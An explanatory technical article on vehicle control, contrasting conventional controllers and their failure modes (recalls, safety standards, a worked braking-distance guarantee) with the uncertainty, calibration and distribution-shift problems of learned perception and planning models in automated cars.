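# Why learned models in open environments create new hazards for vehicle control

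## How does a conventional controller steer and brake a car, and how does it fail?

Vehicle control is the branch of automotive engineering that turns measurements of a car and its surroundings into steering, braking and throttle commands. For most of its history it has relied on control laws, which are formulas or algorithms that engineers write to compute commands from measurements. Cruise control, anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control all work this way. Automated driving systems (the hardware and software that perceive, decide and drive in place of a human driver) also depend on learned models, usually neural networks. A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting to example data, without anyone writing that behaviour out, and it can give a wrong answer even when every part of it works. These cars also drive on public roads, which are an open context, meaning an environment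 that nobody can fully describe at design time and that keeps changing after the car leaves the factory.

Either fact alone makes dangerous behaviour harder to foresee, and an automated car faces both. Understanding how older controllers work and fail helps show what changed. Their failures are sometimes serious, and most of these controllers are still in the car underneath the neural networks.

### The control loop

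Every controller in a car repeats the same cycle. Sensors measure something, such as wheel speed. Software estimates the other quantities it needs that no sensor measures directly. A control law computes a command, and an actuator (a throttle valve, a brake valve, a steering motor) carries it out. The sensors then measure the car's response, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the car's response to one command affects the next measurement. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) describes the loop with two functions. The process $P$, here the car on the road, takes a command $u$ and yields a new output $y$. The controller $C$ takes the error $e = r - y$, the difference between the desired value $r$ and the output, and yields the next command, $u = C(e)$.

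Cruise control, which Chrysler introduced in 1958, is about the simplest case. The driver sets a speed $r$, and a common control law for the throttle is

$$u = k_P\, e + k_I \int e \, dt.$$

The proportional part, with gain $k_P$, opens the throttle further when the present error is larger. The integral part adds up past errors, which lets the car hold its speed on a hill. If the speed and throttle have both settled, the sum has stopped changing, which happens only when the error $e$ is zero. This is true whatever the car's mass or the hill's steepness, so the same formula works for a car carrying only its driver and for one towing a trailer, as long as the engine has enough power.

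Anti-lock brakes (ABS) need more estimation. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines ABS as the part of a brake system that automatically controls wheel slip during braking, starting from the measured rotation of the wheels. Slip is the fraction by which the tread's rolling speed falls below the car's speed. If the car moves at 20 m/s and the tread rolls at 17 m/s, slip is 0.15; a locked wheel has a slip of 1. Tyres on most hard surfaces grip best at moderate slip, and a locked front wheel cannot steer. So the controller releases brake pressure when slip climbs too high and restores it when the wheel has spun up again. Toyota described this cycle as repeating many times per second. To calculate slip, the controller also needs the car's speed. Under hard braking all four wheels may slip, so their rotation understates that speed, and the software has to estimate it.

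Electronic stability control also contains a model of the car. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines it as a system with a closed-loop algorithm that limits understeer, where the car turns less than the driver steers, and oversteer, where the tail swings out and the car turns too much. The system measures the yaw rate (how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis) and monitors the driver's steering. In a typical design, the software compares the measured yaw rate with the rate that a simple model of the car predicts for that steering angle and speed. If the two differ too much, the system brakes individual wheels to turn the car back, and it can also change engine torque. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011), the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires the system on every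 light vehicle built from September 1, 2011, and points to large safety benefits in crash data.

Control engineers ask two things of such a loop before they trust it. Stability means that after a small push the car settles back instead of swinging further and further away. Robustness to bounded disturbances means that as long as the pushes stay below a known size, the error stays below a known size too. A stripped-down cruise control, with only the proportional part and a throttle setting that balances air drag on the flat, shows both. For a car of mass $m$, gain $k$ and a disturbing force $d$ from hills and wind, the error obeys $m\,\dot e = -k e + d$. If $d$ never exceeds $D$ in size, then

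$$|e(t)| \le |e(0)|\, e^{-kt/m} + D/k.$$

The initial error dies away, and the remaining error cannot exceed $D/k$. For a 1,500 kg car with a gain $k$ of 1,500 newtons per m/s of error, a 3% hill pulls the car back with about 440 newtons, so the speed ends up within 0.3 m/s of the set value. The formula does not cover disturbances larger than $D$.

Feedback can also destabilize a car. If the gain is high and corrections arrive late, each one acts on an error that has already passed, and the car oscillates when it would have been steady without the controller. Engineers therefore have to prove or test stability for each design.

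### A braking guarantee and what it rests on

Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. At most 0.3 s pass before the brakes take full effect, and the distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 m. The control law is a single rule: brake fully once the measured distance falls to

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + \varepsilon = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} + 20 \times 0.3 + 0.5 = 40 + 6 + 0.5 = 46.5 \text{ m}.$$

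When the reading reaches 46.5 m, the true distance is at least 46 m, because the sensor's error is at most 0.5 m. The car covers at most 6 m during the delay, which leaves at least 40 m. From 20 m/s, with a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², the car needs at most 40 m to stop. This proves that the car stops before the obstacle or, in the worst case, just at it.

No test drive enters into this. The conclusion follows from the stated bounds by arithmetic, and it holds for every combination of friction, delay and sensor error inside them, including combinations that nobody has tried. But it holds only if all of the following are true:

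- The car's real speed is no higher than 20 m/s when the reading crosses the threshold, and it does not rise during the delay.
- The deceleration stays at 5 m/s² or more until the car stands still, whatever the tyres, the load, the slope, the road surface and the temperature of the brakes.
- The 0.3 s cover everything between the crossing of the threshold and full braking: the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation, the build-up of brake pressure.
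- The range error never exceeds 0.5 m.
- The obstacle does not move towards the car, and nothing else enters the gap.
- The sensors and software register the obstacle as an obstacle in the car's path, and do so before it is 46.5 m away.
- The code does what the formula prescribes, and the computer and the brakes work.

The speeds below show how much depends on each bound. Each speed comes from the same equations, with one bound broken and everything else at its worst permitted value.

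| What goes wrong | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| The road allows only 3 m/s² | 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| The delay is 0.5 s | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| The range error is 3 m | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) |
| The car really travels at 22 m/s | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |
| The software registers the obstacle only at 25 m | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |

Engineers can measure friction, delay, range error and speed error on a test track and add a margin. If the margin assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s², the braking point moves out to about 73 m, and a car that brakes this early will often brake for things that would have moved out of its path. Track measurements are less useful for bounding how late the car will recognize the obstacle, since that may depend on what the obstacle looks like and what stands in front of it.

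### Ways in which conventional controllers fail

The simplest failure is a broken part. CarComplaints, a website that tracks vehicle defects, reported in *Chrysler Voyagers and Pacificas Recalled For Brake Pedal Sensors* that a capacitor in the brake pedal position sensor may have cracked in more than 2,000 minivans from the 2025 and 2026 model years. A cracked capacitor can disable stability control. Regulators have long expected such failures. NHTSA's laboratory procedure for testing car brakes requires that a car still be able to stop when part of the brake system, the power assist or ABS has failed. Such a procedure depends on listing the failures in advance, which was possible for hydraulic brakes.

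Parts also drift without breaking. *Chrysler Recalls 82,843 Ram 1500 Trucks Over Brake Software Bug* (Potter, 2026) describes pickups whose ABS software does not adapt correctly as readings from the brake pedal sensor shift over time. The module then no longer tracks the pedal's position correctly. The brake lights can come on and the truck can shift out of Park with no foot on the pedal, and stability control and forward collision warning can stop working even though neither is itself faulty. By October 2026, the manufacturer had recorded 6,001 warranty claims and one crash possibly linked to the defect.

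Coding faults can be worse, because every copy of the software has the same fault. Volvo Car USA described one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), which covers 11,469 plug-in hybrid and electric cars. These cars have a driving mode in which the electric motor slows the car whenever the driver lifts off the accelerator. A driver who coasted downhill in that mode for at least a minute and a half without touching the brake pedal could then press it and get no brake pressure, without warning. Volvo attributed the defect to an erroneous software change in the brake control module and knew of three accidents, none with injuries. NHTSA put the coasting time at a minute and forty seconds. It traced the defect to an over-the-air update issued to remedy an earlier recall, over rearview cameras that failed when the car backed up.

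The Volvo case shows that conventional control software can also fail unexpectedly. Carmakers have understood this braking function for decades, yet an update meant to repair a camera disabled the brakes on a long descent. Volvo received the first report on May 13, 2025, but could not reproduce the fault until June 11. It then launched the recall within a week. As of July 15, about 1,000 cars still lacked the repair.

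Saturation is a subtler failure, in which the control law ignores an actuator's limit and commands more than the car can deliver. On a steep hill, a cruise controller may open the throttle fully while the car still falls below the set speed. The controller's integral term keeps adding up the error, so after the crest the throttle stays open for some time after the car has regained its speed, and the car overshoots. The usual solution is to stop adding up the error once the actuator reaches its limit. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a set of teaching models, includes a controller with this "anti-windup" compensation. Braking can saturate too, because tyre grip limits the available force. On ice, a command to decelerate at 8 m/s² may produce only 1 m/s².

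A control law can also contain a wrong model of the vehicle. The yaw rate that stability control predicts is correct only for a certain mass, wheelbase and set of tyres, so a heavy load on the roof can make the prediction wrong. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023), a survey of model-based and learned methods, lists modelling errors, simplifications and linearisation among the main reasons why automated vehicles are hard to validate. Sometimes the model omits a whole situation. *Vanderhall Recalls Brawley GTS Electric Recreational Off Highway Vehicles*, a recall notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes brakes that could engage while the vehicle was in the air after a jump, so that it landed on locked wheels. The firm had six reports, none with injuries, and released new firmware in September 2026. The software probably inferred the vehicle's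 motion from the wheels, which doesn't work when they are off the ground.

Finally, a bound can fail even when every part works and the code runs as written. The 2010 Toyota Prius slows down with both an electric system that recovers energy and an ordinary hydraulic one, and ABS has to manage the two together. Owners complained that the braking seemed to vanish for a moment on bumps and potholes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2010), the closing summary of the agency's investigation, lists 1,427 complaints, with 62 crashes and 12 injuries. Owners and the manufacturer reported these, and NHTSA did not establish that the brakes caused them. Toyota recalled the cars and reprogrammed the ABS unit. According to the Australian recall notice, *Toyota Motor Corporation Australia Limited*, the braking force may come back slightly weaker after ABS activates for a moment on an icy or bumpy road while the driver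 is holding the pedal lightly. Even a slight loss can matter, because in the example above, losing a tenth of the deceleration lengthens the braking distance from 40 m to 44.4 m, which breaks the guarantee.

### How engineers look for these faults

A fault tree starts from the accident that engineers want to prevent and works backwards. The top event might be "the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow". Below it are the possible causes: the pedal linkage breaks, both hydraulic circuits lose pressure, or the control module blocks the build-up of pressure. Cars have two circuits so that they can still brake if one leaks. If each circuit failed independently in one car out of 10,000 a year, both would fail in one out of 100 million. That calculation doesn't hold for a software fault in a module that serves both circuits, because the fault can disable them together. The Volvo defect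 was a fault of this kind.

Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from each way a component can fail to the effect on the car. Gleirscher lists both among the usual methods, along with two others. Hazard and operability studies take each function and ask what happens if it comes too late, too strongly or not at all. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands in the control loop, even where no component has failed. The number of cases grows quickly. In Gleirscher's example of a highly automated car, ten causal factors, including a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, combined into 7,128 possible states. Keeping only the direct routes into a hazardous event left 112, few enough for a tool to search exhaustively. For conventional brakes, this kind of analysis has an established form. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional,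 Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies it to a system with ABS, traction control and stability control. NHTSA has also published an assessment of automated lane centring, which steers continuously, together with the steering and braking systems it relies on.

The analysis yields requirements, for instance that full brake pressure must be available within 0.3 s. Engineers trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, the lines of code that implement it and a test that would fail if the code were wrong. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so they can find both requirements that were never implemented and code that nobody asked for, which may do harm.

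Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The weakest criterion requires every statement to run at least once, and a stronger one requires every branch to go both ways. For the most critical code, engineers want evidence that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself. If the brakes are to engage when the obstacle is near and the speed is above zero, the tests must show that changing only the obstacle's distance can change the braking decision, and that changing only the speed can too.

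These methods find deviations from the specification, so they cannot find a requirement that is missing from it. They are also weaker on faults that occur only after a particular sequence of events, such as ninety seconds of coasting in one mode with no foot on the pedal, because tests can run every branch of the code without ever producing that sequence.

### Hazards with and without a malfunction

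The car industry's main safety standards reflect this history. ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which means safety from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Widen (2024) set out its definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Harm means injury to people, and malfunctioning behaviour means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Engineers combine each hazard with the situations in which it could arise, then rate each combination by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in that situation, and how well a driver could still avert the harm. The rating determines how rigorous development must be.

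Under these definitions, the Volvo defect is clearly a hazard, because the car was not designed to lose its brakes. Koopman and Widen point out that the scheme assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. They add that the rating for driver control is questionable when there is no driver.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It keeps the older definition of risk but drops the word "malfunctioning" from the definition of hazard, which becomes a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the level of the whole vehicle. Under the standard, hazardous behaviour results from a functional insufficiency, which can be either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance. An insufficiency may have no effect for years until a specific circumstance, called the triggering condition, turns it into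 dangerous behaviour.

The braking example can show both kinds. Suppose the engineers wrote the rule for stationary obstacles, and a parked trailer rolls backwards down a slope towards the car. The sensor measures correctly, the code computes 46.5 m correctly, and the car hits the trailer. The insufficiency is in the specification, which did not cover moving obstacles, and the rolling trailer is the triggering condition. Now suppose the specification is complete, but the radar receives no echo from a motorcycle in heavy spray until it is 25 m away. This is a performance insufficiency, and the spray is the triggering condition. Koopman and Widen regard such limits as inevitable in any system that senses its surroundings, because some radar pulses do not return, range is finite, objects block the view of other objects, and noise enters the computer's model of the world.

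Neither case involves a learned model. The Prius recall, which predates ISO 21448 by twelve years, arguably belongs here too. The ABS programming was the insufficiency, and light braking on a bumpy road was the trigger. The standard describes a kind of hazard that conventional controllers already had. For automated cars, it adds a procedure for finding hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Developers search for them by analysis and by driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that even these definitions are wide enough. A driverless taxi that stops because it cannot handle a scene safely has avoided a crash, but it may be blocking a fire engine.

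### Where learned models enter

Most automated driving systems divide the task into modules. Localisation works out where the car is, and perception identifies what is around it. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Iberraken and Adouane found in 2023 that this modular design was the most common in the industry and that many architectures had at least one AI-based module.

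Engineers brought in learned models because they had no equations for some parts of driving. In 2013 Daimler and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology sent an automated Mercedes over the roughly 100 km route of Bertha Benz's 1888 drive, through cities and 23 villages. An optimisation method computed the trajectory, and conventional steering and speed controllers followed it. The team judged the car's driving far inferior to that of an attentive human. They said it needed to improve at interpreting traffic scenes and predicting what others will do, and no one has a formula for either task. Stanley, the Stanford robot that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, had already used machine learning in a broadly conventional architecture. Its main difficulties were finding the road and detecting obstacles.

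The boundary between the learned and hand-written parts of a controller can lie almost anywhere. In one design that Iberraken and Adouane review, a network reduces the camera image to 13 numbers, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane marking, and a conventional controller computes the commands from them. Its developers tested it in a racing simulator. An end-to-end design uses a single network to turn sensor data into an output. ALVINN, a research system from 1989, computed a steering angle from a camera image and laser range data. Nvidia's PilotNet later computed one from the raw pixels of a single front camera, after training on recordings of human driving. Other end-to-end networks produce a trajectory, and a conventional controller computes the commands to follow it. Nvidia's engineers argued that a network trained as a whole drives better than modules tuned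 one by one. Iberraken and Adouane acknowledge the appeal of this approach but object that functional safety needs guarantees that are hard to give for a network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

How learning affects the 46.5 m depends on the car's design. In a modular car, the braking rule and its proof can stay the same, but a perception network now detects the obstacle and estimates its distance. The half-metre bound on the range error and the assumption that the car registers the obstacle in time are therefore claims about a function fitted to examples. An end-to-end car may have no variable for the distance to the obstacle, in which case engineers have nothing to apply the bound to.

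## Why is a learned model uncertain even when nothing is broken?

The braking guarantee holds only if the distance reading stays within half a metre of the truth. With a radar, engineers can trace the error to causes such as noise and timing, measure each one and add a margin. A network that estimates distance from a camera image also makes errors, but these depend on millions of numbers that no engineer chose, and engineers have no list of causes to measure.

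### How a network gets its behaviour

A perception network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class such as car or person and a confidence between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the first boxes are random too. Engineers run the network on a batch of images, compare its boxes with those people drew on the same images, and compute a loss, a number that grows with the disagreement. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on images they held back from training.

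Nobody writes a definition of a truck for a learned detector. Its specification is the set of labelled images it is trained on, whereas a brake controller has a requirements document. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. The labels covered 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, so the training set had about fifty cars for every bus, and it had no night images. If none of the buses lies on its side, the training set doesn't specify what an overturned bus looks like, but a trained detector will still produce some output when given an image of one.

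The usual checks on brake software are much less effective on a learned model. Engineers cannot trace "detect buses" to particular lines of code, because the behaviour is spread over the weights. Processing a single image runs nearly every statement in the program, so full statement coverage is almost no evidence that the model works. The training data also do not determine which function the network learns. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that two networks can reach the same loss and still fail on entirely different inputs. Training also involves chance, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds that a trained network may get even some of its training examples wrong.

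### What a low average error leaves open

Training aims at a low average loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the standard theory and asked whether it is enough for safety. Let $h$ be the network, $X$ an input, $Y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. The expected risk is the average loss over everything the network could meet, weighted by how often it occurs:

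$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(h(X),Y)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs and correct answers in real use, and nobody knows it for public roads. Engineers therefore work with the empirical risk, the average over $m$ examples they have collected:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1),y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}.$$

The empirical risk on held-back examples approaches the expected risk as the number of examples, $m$, grows, provided the examples are drawn independently from the same roads and conditions as real use. A network generalises well if its loss stays low on such examples.

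The braking proof needs the error in every distance estimate to stay within the half-metre limit, and a low average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a network's average error over 10,000 test images is 0.1 m, a fifth of the limit. The errors add up to 1,000 m, but they could be spread in many ways. One image could have an error of 40 m if the others average slightly under 0.1 m, or 2,000 images could each have an error of half a metre and the rest none. In general, if the average loss is $R$, the share of inputs whose loss reaches some value $a$ is at most $R/a$. An average of 0.1 m therefore guarantees only that no more than a fifth of the test images reach the half-metre limit. It gives no limit for the image in front of the car now.

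A largest error of 0.4 m across 10,000 test images doesn't guarantee that the next error will be smaller, because the next image may resemble none of them. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways in which averages can mislead as well. The examples may come from a different distribution than the one the car drives in. They may also come from the right distribution but leave large regions almost empty, where the network's output depends more on the type of function the engineers chose than on any data. And because a car meets a finite series of situations, its losses can exceed even a correctly estimated average.

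The loss also measures disagreement with the labels, which is a poor measure of how badly an error could injure someone. Abrecht and colleagues note that a common classification loss does not account for how much more dangerous it is to mistake a person for road than a bus for a truck. Engineers can add weights for severity, but they then have to decide how much each mistake matters.

### Noise and missing knowledge

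A distant pedestrian at dusk may cover a dozen pixels that would look the same if they came from a signpost. This ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise in the data. More images of this kind won't resolve it, but a better camera or a lower speed could help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A network trained without images of horse-drawn carriages may fail on a sharp picture of one, and adding such images to the training set would help.

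The probability that one network outputs does not reveal which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is ahead, the entropy of a probability $p$ is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit at 50% and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Writing $\theta$ for the weights of one network, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

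$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y|x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y|x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta\,|\,x).$$

The expected entropy on the right is the average uncertainty within the individual networks, and it serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information $I$, which serves as the epistemic part, is how much the uncertainty would fall if we knew which network to trust.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
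|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

The average is 50% in both of the top two cases, so it cannot distinguish them. In one, both networks give probabilities near 50%, treating the image as ambiguous. In the other, one network gives a probability near 0% and the other near 100%, which suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer.

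The bottom row shows the method's weakness. Two networks trained on the same data share its gaps, and both can be 99% confident of the same wrong answer. The mutual information is then zero even though neither network knows the right answer, because it detects missing knowledge only where the networks disagree. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is also a prediction, and is as unreliable on new inputs as any other. They add that the model, or even the whole system, may be unable to measure some uncertainty. Rueß and Burton describe conditions of this sort, which were unknown when the specification was written.

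### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and her colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, listed the sources of such weaknesses for engineers. Their list covers perception networks that learn from labelled data, but not end-to-end driving.

| Where the concern arises | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Engineers can specify the operating conditions only roughly; the data cover too little of them; the world changes over time |
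| Data and their preparation | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; a mismatch between the recorded data and what the car's sensors deliver |
| The network itself | Side effects of choices made in training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Gaps between what people intend, specify and build; metrics that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases |

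Each concern is a source of functional insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 defines them. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that has never trained on a certain road sign requiring cars to stop. When the sign appears, the network misreads it, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops and no hazard follows. Only eight of the fourteen concerns on the list, those about data and about the network, are specific to deep learning. The other six apply to any component of an automated car.

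### Confidence and how to measure it

Many classifiers turn their internal scores $z_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the scores are 5 for person and 0 for car, bus and truck, the probability of "person" is 98%. The four probabilities always add up to one, even when the object belongs to none of these classes. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many datasets lack. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, and a prediction module that then assumes walking pace would place the rider well behind the scooter's actual position.

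A model's confidence can even rise as inputs get further from its training examples. Suppose a classifier with one input $x$ gives one of two classes the probability $1/(1+e^{-2x})$ and was trained on examples between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$ the probability is 88%. At $x = 5$, far beyond any example, it is 99.995%. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the dividing line at $x = 0$, but Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this distance means little where there were no training examples.

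A well-calibrated detector is right in about 70% of the cases in which its confidence is 70%. To measure how far a detector falls short, engineers sort its detections into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error

$$ECE = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of detections, $acc$ the share that is correct and $conf$ the average confidence. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes. In one bin are 600 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 480 are correct, a gap of 0.1. The other bin has 400 boxes with a confidence of 0.6, of which 220 are correct, a gap of 0.05. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

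For a car, the object's location also matters. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the measure in which a box whose centre is 1 m off counts as half correct and one that is 2 m off counts as wrong.

Engineers can correct much of a model's overconfidence after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant fitted on held-back data. A constant of 2 would lower the 98% above to 80% and leave "person" as the top class. But the method applies the same correction to every input, and Beemelmanns and colleagues argue that it therefore fails under distribution shift, when the car meets situations unlike those in the training data. Their alternative adjusts the correction for each detection, based on how similar its internal features are to those of correct detections in training. They report better calibration than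 the standard methods for a camera detector and a lidar detector, on both ordinary and shifted data.

A detector's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling correct boxes from incorrect ones. If a detector gives every box a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero. Calibration error also counts only the boxes that a detector produces, so a pedestrian it never detects does not affect the result.

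### Small changes with large effects

In the braking rule, the formula shows that half a metre of range error moves the braking point by half a metre. A network has too many inputs for anyone to read its sensitivity off this way, and small changes in many of them can add up. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's million pixel values, each weighted by plus or minus 0.001, and every pixel changes by 1% of its range. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 10, which is twice the lead that produced 98% confidence in "person". Real networks are not linear, but many behave roughly as if they were when the changes are small.

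This explains why ordinary camera noise seldom causes these errors while a deliberately computed pattern can. Researchers have known about such patterns for more than a decade. Abrecht and colleagues describe a patch placed in the scene that makes a network miss a stop sign, so the car may not stop. Training on altered images makes a network harder to fool, but it can lower accuracy on normal images or weaken resistance to other disturbances.

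A network's detections can also be unstable without an attacker. In an older experiment, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. In video, a network may detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed, which makes the object harder for software to track.

### Cues that happen to work

Training favors any pattern in the data that lowers the loss, whether or not it is relevant to the task. For a planner trained and tested on the same streets, location is one such pattern.

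In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end planners, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split that assigns whole areas to either training or testing, and trained each planner once on the original split and once on the new one. They tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, but the version from the original split had often trained on other drives through the same place. The benchmark gives a plan up to 100 points, with zero for serious failures such as leaving the road.

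| Planner | Trained on the original split | Trained on the geographic split |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 |

The loss is concentrated where an earlier training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at such places and 0.7 elsewhere. Earlier drives made no clear difference to the Ego-MLP model, which uses only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a street. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also output a map of their surroundings, and 65% of that map showed ground that no camera could see. DiffusionDrive from the original split drew the hidden road almost as accurately as the visible road, although it has no memory of earlier moments in the drive. Some of its maps matched a place's stored labels even where the camera images suggested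 something else. A planner that works this way may predict a kerb's old position after roadworks have moved it.

Löwens and colleagues, however, had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's performance on a test that partly uses artificially re-rendered views. They concluded that memorised locations are an unlikely explanation for good planning. When Poh and colleagues repeated the removal and tested on recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. The two experiments used different planners and different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Poh and colleagues leave open whether the drop would also appear with re-rendered views.

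The change was larger when a planner was moved to another country. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests SparseDrive, a planner trained only on Boston data, in three districts of Singapore. Its average distance from the human driver's path was 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in Singapore. The rate at which its planned paths collided with other objects rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model during the test recovered part of the loss in all three districts. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, which probably explains some of the difference. The Boston figure may also be too good, since the usual split of this dataset has many of the same streets in training and test.

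Labels can mislead in a similar way, because the people who draw the boxes make mistakes and follow rules that other people wrote. Abrecht and colleagues point out that such errors affect both training and testing. If the labellers leave out half-hidden cyclists in both, a network that ignores them can still get a perfect test score. More careful labelling reduces the problem, but Abrecht and colleagues consider perfect labels unattainable because the right label depends on the context and on how the rules are worded.

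### Bad weather and different cameras

Mahin and colleagues tested their five detectors, which were trained only on images of clear days, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a dataset called ACDC. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A box is correct if it overlaps the labelled box enough.

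| Detector | Score on clear days | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

YOLO11m found 36% of the labelled people at night, compared with 55% on clear days. It found five of the 22 trucks at night, but 22 is too few for a reliable percentage, as is the total of 23 buses in the fog images.

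Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops solely to the change in conditions, but their design cannot show this. The clear images come from American roads and the others from Switzerland, so the cameras, streets and vehicles changed along with the weather. The fog results suggest that these differences matter. Three of the five detectors lost nothing in fog, more likely because the foggy scenes were easier in other respects than because fog does no harm. Clear-weather images from the Swiss cameras would separate the effect of the conditions from that of the other differences. DETR's low score on clear days suggests that its training went badly, so its last place is weak evidence about detectors of its type. The study is best read as a measure of what happens when the training data lack night images, which a carmaker would include.

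YOLO11m's detection score fell by more than half between clear days and night, but its calibration error fell too, from 0.021 to 0.014, so by this measure its confidence became slightly more reliable. Calibration error leaves out the objects the model missed, so a safety engineer who looked only at YOLO11m's calibration would have seen no sign of trouble. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain.

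Test data for bad weather are generally scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a set of real fog photographs with only 101 images. It also notes that most studies report average precision, which summarizes performance over many confidence thresholds, while a detector in a car has to work at a single chosen threshold.

Simulation allows cleaner comparisons because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) compared simulated camera positions on an SUV and a small car. When detectors trained on one arrangement were tested on the other, their mean average precision fell by 19.6% on average. The most robust design, BEVFormer, lost 7.2%. The study attributes the loss to overfitting, meaning that the detectors had adapted too closely to one set of cameras. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization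 in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical scenes through many camera arrangements and also found that robustness depends strongly on the detector's design. A carmaker that moves a network to a new car model therefore cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

### What larger models have changed

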